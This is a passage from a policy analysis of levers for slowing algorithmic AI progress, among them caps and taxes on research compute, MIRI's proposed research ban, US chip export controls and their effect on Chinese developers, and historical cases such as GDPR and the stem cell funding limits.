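Barnett's catalogue often omits the compute needed to validate a method at a useful scale. It does include one such validation, for a method of training a model to fill in missing text in the middle of a passage. The original experiments used 6.6 × 10²² operations, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² to validate the method. A developer with a limited research budget might therefore read about a discovery that took little compute and still lack the compute to test it properly.

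### A layered limit on research compute

In June 2026, felipecalerof proposed combining three restrictions. The main one is a cap on the total compute a company may use for research in a year. Below the cap, a progressive tax would make each extra unit of research compute more expensive, with an exemption for small developers. A separate cap on individual training runs would act as a backstop.

He assigns a different purpose to each part. The research cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model that its developer can't control. The tax is for harms that grow gradually and that society needs time to adapt to. The backstop stops a company from putting its whole research allowance into one enormous run. It also takes effect sooner than the research cap, which takes time to slow the improvement of methods. The regulator could raise or lower all the limits as evidence came in,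 and give a larger research allowance to a company with an approved safety case.

The example rule resembles the research cap alone. A calculation shows why the backstop matters. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute, 10 of them for its final run. Without a rule, after three years it would use 270 units for the final run and 2,430 for experiments. The rule would allow it 520 units in total, so if it still used 270 for the final run, it would have only 250 left for experiments.

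With the same weights as before, algorithmic efficiency would then rise 5.9-fold over three years, compared with 9-fold if the developer cut final runs and experiments equally. But the final run would grow 27-fold instead of 5.2-fold, so effective compute would rise about 160-fold instead of 47-fold. Without a backstop, the rule could slow algorithmic progress more than equal cuts would and still allow much more capable models. A backstop would keep the final run at 52 units and leave 468 for experiments.

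Classifying compute would be a serious difficulty. A regulator would have to decide whether research compute includes generating artificial training data or running models for the company's own finance department. felipecalerof would include any computing that the company controls and whose output helps its research, as well as failed runs. A regulator could check the declared total by subtracting the compute that serves customers from everything the company owns, but a dishonest company might label experiments as customer work. A large training run would be harder to disguise, which is another reason for the backstop.

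A company might also split itself into several legal entities, each with its own allowance, unless the regulator counted related companies as one. Even with perfect enforcement, limits on individual companies might not slow the field much, because methods spread through publications and between developers. felipecalerof accepts that this could require a limit on the whole field. He also warns that a cap on each company would restrict only the leading companies and let others catch up, which could make some risks worse.

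These caveats also apply to the example rule. Because it limits growth rather than the absolute level, it would restrict small developers as well as leaders unless the law exempted the small ones. An exemption would protect start-ups and universities but give large companies a reason to move research into them.

### Restricting the research itself

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limiting both computing power and research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Barnett does. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

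The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility.

A research ban would accompany these limits because better methods would otherwise keep weakening them. It would cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods of training across many scattered sites, and better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. An international technical body would decide which restricted work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited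 research.

Barnett's catalogue supports the view that a training limit would not prevent discovery. Of the 36 innovations, 24 each took fewer than 10²² operations across all their experiments, though at least six of these needed more chips than an unmonitored site could hold. The list of approved methods would make secret discoveries less useful, since a developer could not openly use a new method in a medium-sized run.

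A rule that banned only publication would force each company to discover more for itself, and would probably slow followers more than leaders. Only five of the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, so its developers benefited greatly from other people's papers. The rule would not stop a company from using its own discoveries.

Scher and colleagues compare their research ban to US controls on nuclear knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private researcher produced it. This doctrine is known as "born secret". The law sets fines and prison terms for unauthorised disclosure. The draft agreement would similarly have each country create an agency to tell researchers what they may not study, receive reports of accidental discoveries and punish violations.

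The comparison has limits, as Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most AI. A nuclear power station is also easier to separate from a bomb than a useful general-purpose model is from a dangerous one. Nuclear inspectors can look for undeclared material, but a new algorithm leaves no such physical trace unless someone trains a model with it.

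Enforcement would rely on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, auditors inside companies, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development. Governments could pay some of them to do other work, as an international programme began doing with Soviet nuclear scientists in 1994. A large secret project would probably attract attention, but a handful of people working on ordinary computers might not. Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

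The ban would also restrict scientific freedom. Even in the nuclear case, it is unclear whether the US Constitution allows such a rule. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide it. The AI ban would affect many more people, and it would be vague about what it prohibits. A researcher might not know whether a small improvement in training counts as a significant advance towards superintelligence, and might avoid research that is allowed for fear of punishment.

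Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that a government could misuse the power to track researchers. They reply that a company or state that controlled a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. That argument depends on superintelligence being possible fairly soon. A regulator who wants only a moderate slowdown has much less reason to accept these drawbacks. Carlsmith adds that restraint is supposed to give safety researchers more time, so the rules have to let their work continue.

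A research ban would probably do the most to slow organised work at large companies, which have payrolls that regulators can inspect and a lot to lose. It would do much less to slow small groups whose discoveries need little compute, and a compute cap has the same weakness. Using both would still help, because a small group that finds a method might lack the chips to benefit from it.

### How fast a fixed training cap loses force

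If efficiency rises by a factor of r each year, a training run at a fixed cap can achieve after t years what would have needed rᵗ times as much compute at the start. The next table applies this to the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations and shows how long it would take before an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could match what a run at that limit could achieve at the start.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Gain after three years | Time until 10²² operations match 10²⁴ today | Three-year gain if the example rule also limits research compute |
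|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.4× | 11 years | 2.3× |
| 3× | 27× | 4 years | 9× |
| 10× | 1,000× | 2 years | 100× |

The last column assumes that slower growth in research compute cuts efficiency growth by a third, as in the earlier calculation with staff growth unchanged. A limit on research compute can therefore make a training cap last longer, but it can't stop the cap from weakening.

The limit on unmonitored chips weakens too. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in three years 0.6 of an H100 could do what 16 H100s can do today, so inspectors would have to track single chips to provide the same assurance. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that monitoring would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

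A developer could also evade a cap by training one model across many small sites, or get more from a permitted model by letting it compute longer on each question. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic between such sites. A capable opponent might disguise that traffic.

The rate to use depends on the size of the cap and on what the regulator wants to prevent. Researchers measured the threefold rate while training runs were growing, and the part of the gain that came from this growth would stop under a fixed cap. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 1.5-fold a year at small scale might therefore seem more appropriate.

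But that estimate comes from a scale far below 10²⁴ operations. A run at the draft agreement's limit would use about 77 times the 2023 training compute for which the MIT researchers calculated a gain of 2.1-fold a year. Developers could still benefit from every scale-dependent method that improves efficiency below the limit. The 1.5-fold rate also leaves out many of the gains from better data and from reasoning models, which a cap on run size might barely affect. The rate would be a suitable estimate for a very tight cap only if those other gains also slowed.

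Progress would at first be much faster on capabilities that larger models already have, because developers under the cap could train on those models' output. Estimates of this kind of catch-up range from 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This source of progress would gradually run out without new large models to learn from. The draft agreement limits some of it by banning further training of older models beyond 10²³ operations.

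If a cap near 10²⁴ operations leaves research unrestricted, threefold a year is a sensible working figure for progress beyond what today's best models can do. Tenfold is a reasonable stress test because it includes post-training and better data. If the cap is meant to stop others from reproducing an existing model, the regulator should use the catch-up rate.

To maintain the same ceiling on capability, the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² after three years. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto.

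### The levers compared

| Lever | What it restricts | Likely effect on algorithmic progress | Main ways of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Size of each run | Smaller payoff from scale-dependent methods, with most discovery unaffected | Better methods weaken it, and developers train across scattered sites or move compute to experiments |
| Cap on research compute | Experiments and final runs | Fewer ideas tested and validated | False labels, split companies, shared discoveries, and large final runs if there is no backstop |
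| Tax on research compute | Cost of experiments and final runs | Companies drop their least valuable experiments | Rich companies pay, and a fixed rate restrains them less as profits grow |
| Data-centre moratorium | Total computing power | Slower growth in research compute, by an uncertain amount | Companies install better chips or take compute from customers |
| Deployment tax | Revenue | Indirect and delayed, through smaller budgets | Investors cover the loss, or customers run open models |
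| Licensing | Release or training, depending on the law | Delayed revenue, or an effect like a training cap | Weak safety standards, or research outside the licence |
| Limit on hiring | Number of researchers | Smaller than a similar limit on compute, at the weights used here | Contractors, new job titles and more spending on compute |
| Limit on immigration | Where researchers work | Slower in the country that imposes it, uncertain for the world | Researchers do the same work abroad |
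| Ban on publication | Sharing of methods | Slower for followers, less so for leaders | Leaks, staff who change jobs and copying from a model's behaviour |
| Ban on research | Discovery and use of new methods | Potentially the largest, if countries can enforce it | Small secret groups, state projects, vague boundaries and court challenges |

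## Check whether research moves to other methods, firms or countries

A rule slows the whole field less than it slows the restricted work if researchers can work around the shortage it creates. They might invent methods that need less of the scarce input, switch to research the rule doesn't cover, or continue at another company or in another country. These moves usually have drawbacks, so an assessor has to estimate how much of the lost progress they would recover.

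### Scarcity and the direction of invention

When an input becomes scarce, inventors have more to gain from methods that save it or improve a substitute. Economists call this induced innovation. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, measured it in the British cotton industry, which lost much of its raw material during the American Civil War (1861–1865).

In 1860, Britain bought 77% of its raw cotton from the southern United States and 17% from India. The Union navy then blockaded the southern ports, and British mills turned to Indian cotton. It was dirtier, its seeds were harder to remove, and machines designed for American cotton tended to cut up its fibres.

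Hanlon collected British patent applications from 1855 to 1876. He identified three types of machine that mattered most for Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibres; and carding machines, which remove dirt. He compared them with 19 other types of preparation and spinning machinery to help separate the effect of the cotton shortage from anything else that might have changed the number of patents during the war.

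The three types made up about 4–6% of these patents before the war and more than 15% at the peak in 1863, then fell back to 6% by 1867. Compared with the other types, their patents roughly tripled during the war. Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 ways of choosing three types from the 22, and almost none showed as large an effect. Patents whose owners later paid to renew them also increased, though that result is less certain. One manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, had no record of making gins before the war and went through four designs in four years.

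The new machines recovered only part of the loss. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of their Indian cotton by weight in 1862 and 15.5–17.9% by 1866–1868, so they were getting about 5–8% more yarn from each pound. But the industry's output had fallen by as much as half during the war. Waste is only one part of productivity, but the shortage clearly did great damage despite the burst of invention.

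Inventors here found better ways to use Indian cotton, the more plentiful substitute. The theory Hanlon tests predicts this when one input can easily replace the other, but predicts that inventors will concentrate on the scarce input when the two are complements. Whitfill and Wu's estimates for compute and researchers are consistent with either case, so it is unclear whether a shortage of compute would mainly produce methods that save compute or methods that make researchers more productive. Hanlon could not rule out that manufacturers improved their machines simply through practice with Indian cotton.

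Under the example rule, with staff growth unchanged, effective compute rises 47-fold over three years instead of 729-fold. Induced innovation would have to make AI methods a further 16 times more efficient to cancel that loss, which is about two and a half years of progress at the threefold annual rate. AI methods improve much faster than cotton machinery did, but it still seems unlikely that they would make up the whole loss. A temporary rule also gives developers less reason to invest in methods that are useful only while compute is scarce. In Britain, some people expected the shortage of American cotton to outlast the war, which made new machinery a better investment.

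### Chip controls and DeepSeek's methods

US export controls on China are a modern test. They began in October 2022, and a tighter version took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Between those dates, Nvidia could sell Chinese customers the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower connections to other chips.

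The US relaxed its controls in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for certain chips with a case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number its maker sells for use in the United States. The scarcity Chinese developers face has therefore varied over time.

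DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. According to its technical report, published in December 2024, V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory to process than the usual 16-bit ones. It also arranged the work so that chips could keep calculating while data moved between them, and limited how many machines processed each piece of text.

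The work on data transfer fits the theory of induced innovation best, because slow connections were the main weakness of the H800. The other methods would save money for any developer, so DeepSeek had reasons to use them even without export controls. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been the problem. His remark suggests that more chips would have helped, but the shortage also gave his engineers a strong reason to work around it.

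### Did the controls help or hurt?

Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence stress efficiency gains. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports their view that American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese ones take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. In Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, the analyst Robert Lea attributes China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers' skill in adapting models to the chips they can get.

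Showing that the controls caused this efficiency would require knowing what the same engineers would have invented with unrestricted access to chips. A low training cost isn't enough evidence, because a company with little money might have made the same choices. We would also need to know how capable Chinese laboratories' models would have been with more chips to show that the controls held them back. Both claims could be true, because a shortage can lead a developer to use each chip better and still leave it with a worse model, much as British mills improved their machinery while producing less cloth.

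There is some evidence of harm from late 2026. On 19 November, the United States began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources on two developers. Moonshot usually makes a major release every six months and expects the gap to grow to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing power. The next flagship model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already late, and one source said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or beyond.

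Z.ai may also be an example of substitution. In late November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The release came within days of the new rule, so the rule can't have prompted the design, though earlier shortages might have.

A study like Hanlon's could compare developers that depend on foreign data centres with those that don't, before and after November 2026. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers mix Nvidia and domestic hardware. If the rule matters, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind the others.

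American companies were making distillation harder at about the same time, which complicates such a comparison. Anthropic reported in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. But Reuters' sources say the new safeguards slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai, so a researcher would have to separate the effects of losing training data from those of losing chips.

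Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation would probably affect AI development sooner, in the post-training used to update existing models. He expects limits on remote computing to affect the large pretraining runs used to build new flagship models.

The terms of the rule support Chan's expectation. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide. On that many chips, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 would take about five months, and Llama 3.1 405B's would take nearly five years. The limit applies to the combined computing power of data centres that share workloads, so a company might still be able to run separate experiments at unconnected sites. The rule therefore resembles a cap on training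 runs more than a cap on research.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

The size of the gap between US and Chinese AI depends on the test. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a study of cyber skills by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covers a less favourable assessment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives several figures from the autumn of 2026. Some of the estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

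| Measured by | Models | Gap from the frontier | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months, compared with 6–10 for most of 2025 | NDTV |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | The Decoder |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models in September 2026 | 3–6 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, compared with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months | Tom's Hardware |
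| Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on LiveBench, a set of tests | 3% lower score | Mint |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 | Tom's Hardware |

Estimates in months are the most useful for judging delay, because a 3% difference in scores could represent a few weeks of progress on one test and a year on another. DeepSeek's own results for V4 put it roughly level with American models of the time, but in CAISI's private tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months older. Tuning for public tests might explain part of the difference. CAISI concludes that the gap is widening, though Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding fairly steady over the same period.

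Rankings also change fast. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on that index in July 2026 to ninth by September. Artificial Analysis later changed its method, which accounts for a little of the wider gap in November. Tom's Hardware projects that the gap could reach nine months. The measurements were made too early to show the effect of the November rule.

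None of these figures measures algorithmic efficiency directly. Suppose that a Chinese model is seven months behind and that the leaders' effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the example without the rule. The model then has a bit more than a quarter of the leaders' effective compute. Its methods must be about 2.8 times as efficient as the leaders' if its developer used a tenth of their training compute, but only about 0.6 times as efficient if it used half. The same gap could therefore mean that Chinese methods are better or worse than American ones, and developers rarely disclose the compute figures needed to tell which. Distillation also makes a developer look more efficient than its own methods are.

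How much restrictions slow China depends largely on Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware credits Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with 2 petaflops (2 million billion operations a second) in a low-precision format, compared with 35 to 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, but he thinks switching to domestic chips could eventually make China's developers less vulnerable to foreign controls. A restriction can therefore slow a country for several years but also make later restrictions less effective.

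### From larger training runs to better use of existing models

If a rule limits large training runs, developers can put more effort into post-training, data and elicitation. Elicitation means finding the prompts, extra training and supporting software that get the best performance from a model. GLM-5.4 shows that a company can keep releasing improved products while its next large model is late.

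Developers may have neglected this kind of work because few people will spend years refining the use of a model if a better one arrives within months. By contrast, thousands of researchers spent years adapting ResNet-50 (an image-recognition network from 2015) and BERT (a language model from 2018) to different tasks. Reasoning models reached the public only in late 2024, so other large gains from post-training may still be undiscovered.

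It is very hard to put an upper limit on those gains. For example, many specialists would probably doubt that a strong team could get today's best model to do most of the tasks in AI research, given four years and a tenth of the compute used to pretrain it. A short test that failed wouldn't prove them right. Careful work on a few models, combined with past trends, could narrow the range of plausible answers, but it couldn't rule out a method that nobody has thought of yet.

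AI developers who could no longer use larger training runs might turn to alternatives that had seemed less attractive. Chipmakers did something similar when they could no longer make a single processor much faster without overheating it. They started putting several processors on one chip, an option they had paid less attention to while easier improvements were available.

However, the chip industry paid for its progress with steadily rising investment, so a large enough cut in research funding could have slowed every approach at once. Performance rose much faster than spending, which suggests that constant funding would have slowed progress but not ended it. The Jones equation gives a similar result for AI.

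How much developers could gain by changing their research depends on the rule. A cap on individual training runs doesn't restrict most post-training, data work and elicitation. The example rule covers all research compute, so these activities would compete with pretraining for the same allowance. Developers would still favour whatever gave the largest improvement per unit of compute. A rule that covers only developers would also let outside users continue experimenting with open-weight models.

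Reasoning models brought an estimated tenfold gain, and another advance of that size would outweigh the 5.2-fold reduction in the size of training runs under the example rule. But it would offset the rule only if the shortage led developers to find it sooner. If they would have found it just as soon without the rule, the rule would still set them back by the same amount.

### What simultaneous discovery shows

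Some people doubt that any of this matters much in the long run, because inventors often make the same discovery independently. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses to do. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Barnett who catalogued the compute behind past innovations.)

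Their examples include the modern process for making aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered separately in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who considered it the norm in science for people to make the same discovery independently. Luke Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, replied to the essay in *Technocalvinism*, which rejects total technological determinism and maintains that people can choose to develop some technologies before others.

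A list of double discoveries is good evidence that few inventions depend on one person. It doesn't show how common double discoveries are, since someone looking for them will overlook cases where only one inventor succeeded. It is also weak evidence about timing. Hall and Héroult both succeeded in 1886, but they had access to much the same science and equipment, so this doesn't show that they would have succeeded that year without it.

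A rule that closes some research teams can delay a discovery even if the remaining teams are almost certain to make it. Suppose ten teams are looking for a new method, and each has a 10% chance of finding it in any year. On average, someone finds it in about 1.5 years. If a rule closes five of the teams, the average rises by about eleven months, to about 2.4 years, but the remaining five still have more than a 99% chance of finding it within ten years.

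With 100 teams, closing half would make almost no difference, because several of the remaining 50 would probably find the method in the first year. Frequent simultaneous discovery would therefore suggest that research effort overlaps a lot. In the Jones equation, this would imply a low λ and a smaller slowdown from any cut in research inputs. Applying this argument requires knowing how often AI laboratories find the same method independently and how far apart in time, but secrecy makes both hard to measure.

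Barnett and colleagues also give an AI example that fits the endogenous view. From Nvidia's revenue, they infer that the compute needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and they date GPT-4's training to 2022. If developers build such models soon after the compute becomes available, delaying the compute should delay the models. They accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and mainly dispute that humanity could give one up permanently. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a three-year slowdown.

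### How ideas, people and computing power cross borders

Developers inside and outside a restricted country can use each other's discoveries through published papers and open-weight models. Most of the innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from other groups, so a rule that slowed DeepSeek's own research would not have stopped it from using those innovations.

Staff know things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and which settings made a method work. A company that hires an experienced researcher may avoid repeating months of costly tests. Contracts can forbid employees to take documents when they leave, but can't easily stop them from using what they have learned. If a national rule makes research at home less attractive, some researchers may take this knowledge to foreign companies, where they can use it on more chips.

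Companies can also stay where they are and rent computing power abroad, but US export controls apply there too. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that, since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. Quartz (2026) reports that the guidance followed questions about whether Chinese companies had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

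The November rule extended the controls from buying chips to renting them. It also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot had reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and was looking for more computing power in Europe. One of Reuters' sources said capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Relocation therefore helped Moonshot for a time but left it exposed when the rules changed.

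Chips that one company can't use may go to another. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the crackdown has left data centres in the region with spare capacity. If American or European developers rent it for research, the rule will have moved computing power from the restricted companies to competitors in other countries without reducing the world total.

Suppose a country carries out 40% of the world's AI research, and a national rule reduces its research by 30%. World research falls by 12% if nobody replaces the lost work, and by 6% if half of it moves abroad. The country's companies can copy many foreign discoveries, so their methods fall behind by less than the 30% drop would suggest, but they may lack the computing power to use those discoveries on a large scale.

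The Chinese case also differs from a rule that restricts the leading developers. Chinese laboratories could learn from more capable American models, and American laboratories kept advancing while the controls were in force. If the example rule bound every leading developer, none of them could catch up by copying a more advanced one. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence that a worldwide limit on research compute would fail. It is much better evidence that a limit on one country's developers can leave them only months behind, as long as developers elsewhere keep advancing.

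## Compare with restrictions that have been tried

Export controls limit what developers in one country can buy. Governments and companies have also restricted data, public money and training runs, sometimes without meaning to slow research. Four cases help test the claim that restricting one input reduces the others: Europe's data protection law, the US limits on funding for stem cell research, Britain's cuts to AI research in the 1970s, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. For each case, the questions are which input the restriction covered, what happened to the other inputs, whether the work moved elsewhere, and whether it recovered.

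### Europe's data law and venture capital

The European Union enacted its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, app developers had to ask customers before using their data to target advertisements, and had to let people see, correct and erase their data. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The law doesn't limit investment, so any fall in investment it caused would be an indirect effect of the kind the feedback loop predicts.

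In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman looked for this effect in records of investment in young technology companies. According to INFORMS, which published the study, the data run from more than two years before the law was enacted to almost a year after it took effect. They compared the change in European deals with the change over the same period in the United States and the rest of the world. If investment had fallen everywhere in 2018, for example because of a weaker world economy, this comparison would remove most of that fall from the estimated effect.

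After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, European companies completed fewer deals and raised less money, relative to companies elsewhere. The drop was largest among newer companies, companies that work with data, and companies that sell to consumers. A privacy law should affect data companies more than others, so this pattern makes it more likely that the GDPR caused the drop.

The size of the effect is less certain. DCI, a research group that supported the work, reported 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal, which together would cut total investment by about half. ITIF (2018), a think tank that had criticised the law, reported from the first version of the study that deals fell by 18% and total investment by more than half. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* gave the published result as a 36% fall in investment.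 All three sources report a fall, but an assessor shouldn't rely on any one figure.

A relative fall can also overstate the loss to the world. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and investors move ten from Europe to the United States. Europe now has 90 and the United States 110, so Europe is 18% behind, even though it has lost only 10% of its deals and the world has lost none.

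Some investors seem to have become more reluctant to invest across borders. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that after the GDPR, established US investors less often invested in European companies either alone or as the leader of a group. In the deals that went ahead, the lead investor tended to be closer to the company. Lead investors help to evaluate a company and organise its financing, so some European founders may have lost expertise as well as money.

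Investors don't always react as soon as a government announces a rule. The text of the GDPR was public for two years before it came into force, but Jia and colleagues found that it affected investment considerably less in those years than afterwards. Investors may have doubted that regulators would enforce the law strictly, or waited to see what compliance would cost. Investment in young companies may therefore adjust much more slowly than share prices do.

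### Europe's data law and new apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of them to leave. In the quarters after the law took effect, developers launched half as many new apps as before. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, the researchers estimated that the law reduces both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third in the long run.

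The fall in new apps probably matters more for innovation than the departures, since many of the apps that left may have had hardly any users. Developers can't reliably tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of launches is likely to prevent some successes. A limit on AI experiments could have a similar effect.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) raises a serious objection to the estimate of departures. It points out that the study has no control condition and omits a key variable, and concludes that the study probably overestimates the departures and that other factors may explain them better. Without a group of apps that the law did not affect, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the GDPR from that of other changes in the store at about the same time. If Google had removed a large number of old apps in the same months, for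 example, the study would attribute their removal to the law. The missing control group weakens the figure for new apps in the same way.

The investment study is therefore the stronger evidence, since it compares Europe with other places. It supports one link in the loop, that restricting data reduces capital. Neither study tracked the researchers and engineers who might have worked for the missing companies. The studies also can't show whether the industry recovered, because the investment data end within a year of the law taking effect and the app data in October 2019.

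### US limits on funding for stem cell research

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists obtain them from embryos, which made public funding for the research controversial. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that scientists keep growing in a laboratory.

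This policy restricted one source of money for one part of the field. ITIF (2012) calls it a ban on federal funding, which is incorrect. *Growing Stem Cells*, an early version of the main study of the policy (by Furman, Murray and Stern), notes that the policy allowed the first federal funding for this kind of research. Scientists could also still use newer cell lines with non-federal money.

Even so, the restriction affected other inputs. Scientists who worked outside the federal limits had to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells become brain cells at the Salk Institute in California, said he was limiting his effort in the field because the work took time and resources from other projects. A scientist who had money, staff and equipment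 might therefore have been unable to use them together.

Furman and colleagues measured the effect using records of scientific papers and citations. They applied difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected research with the change in similar research that the policy did not affect. They found that US research on human embryonic stem cells was 35–40% below the level expected without the policy.

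The field was new, so US research output could have grown every year and still been well below the expected level. The delay depends on how fast output would otherwise have grown. A shortfall of 35–40% is a delay of about eight months if output would have doubled every year, and about two years if it would have grown 25% a year.

US research recovered after 2003. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, attribute the recovery to researchers at elite US institutions and to those with international partners. Elite institutions could probably raise private money and pay for separate laboratories more easily than others. Foreign partners could work with cell lines that US federal money did not cover, so some of the work could move abroad even when the American scientists stayed at home.

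The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* goes further and argues that the policy increased funding and research worldwide by prompting state governments, companies and philanthropists to support the field. That may be true of the later years, but it doesn't contradict the early shortfall, because new funders need time to organise. It is also hard to know how much these funders would have given without the controversy.

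The stem cell case shows the weakness of restricting only one source of money. US research started to recover after about two years, less than the three years of the example rule. But the example rule limits how much research compute a company may use, whoever pays for it. A philanthropist could fund a separate stem cell laboratory, but couldn't buy a company a larger compute allowance. Foreign partners could still help if the rule applied in only one country.

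### Britain's cuts after the Lighthill report

The third case concerns AI itself, at a time when universities did much of the research with state funding. In the early 1970s, the Science Research Council was the main funder of scientific research at British universities. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, this was meant to help the council decide which funding requests to support. Lighthill was an expert in fluid dynamics and said he had no previous acquaintance with AI.

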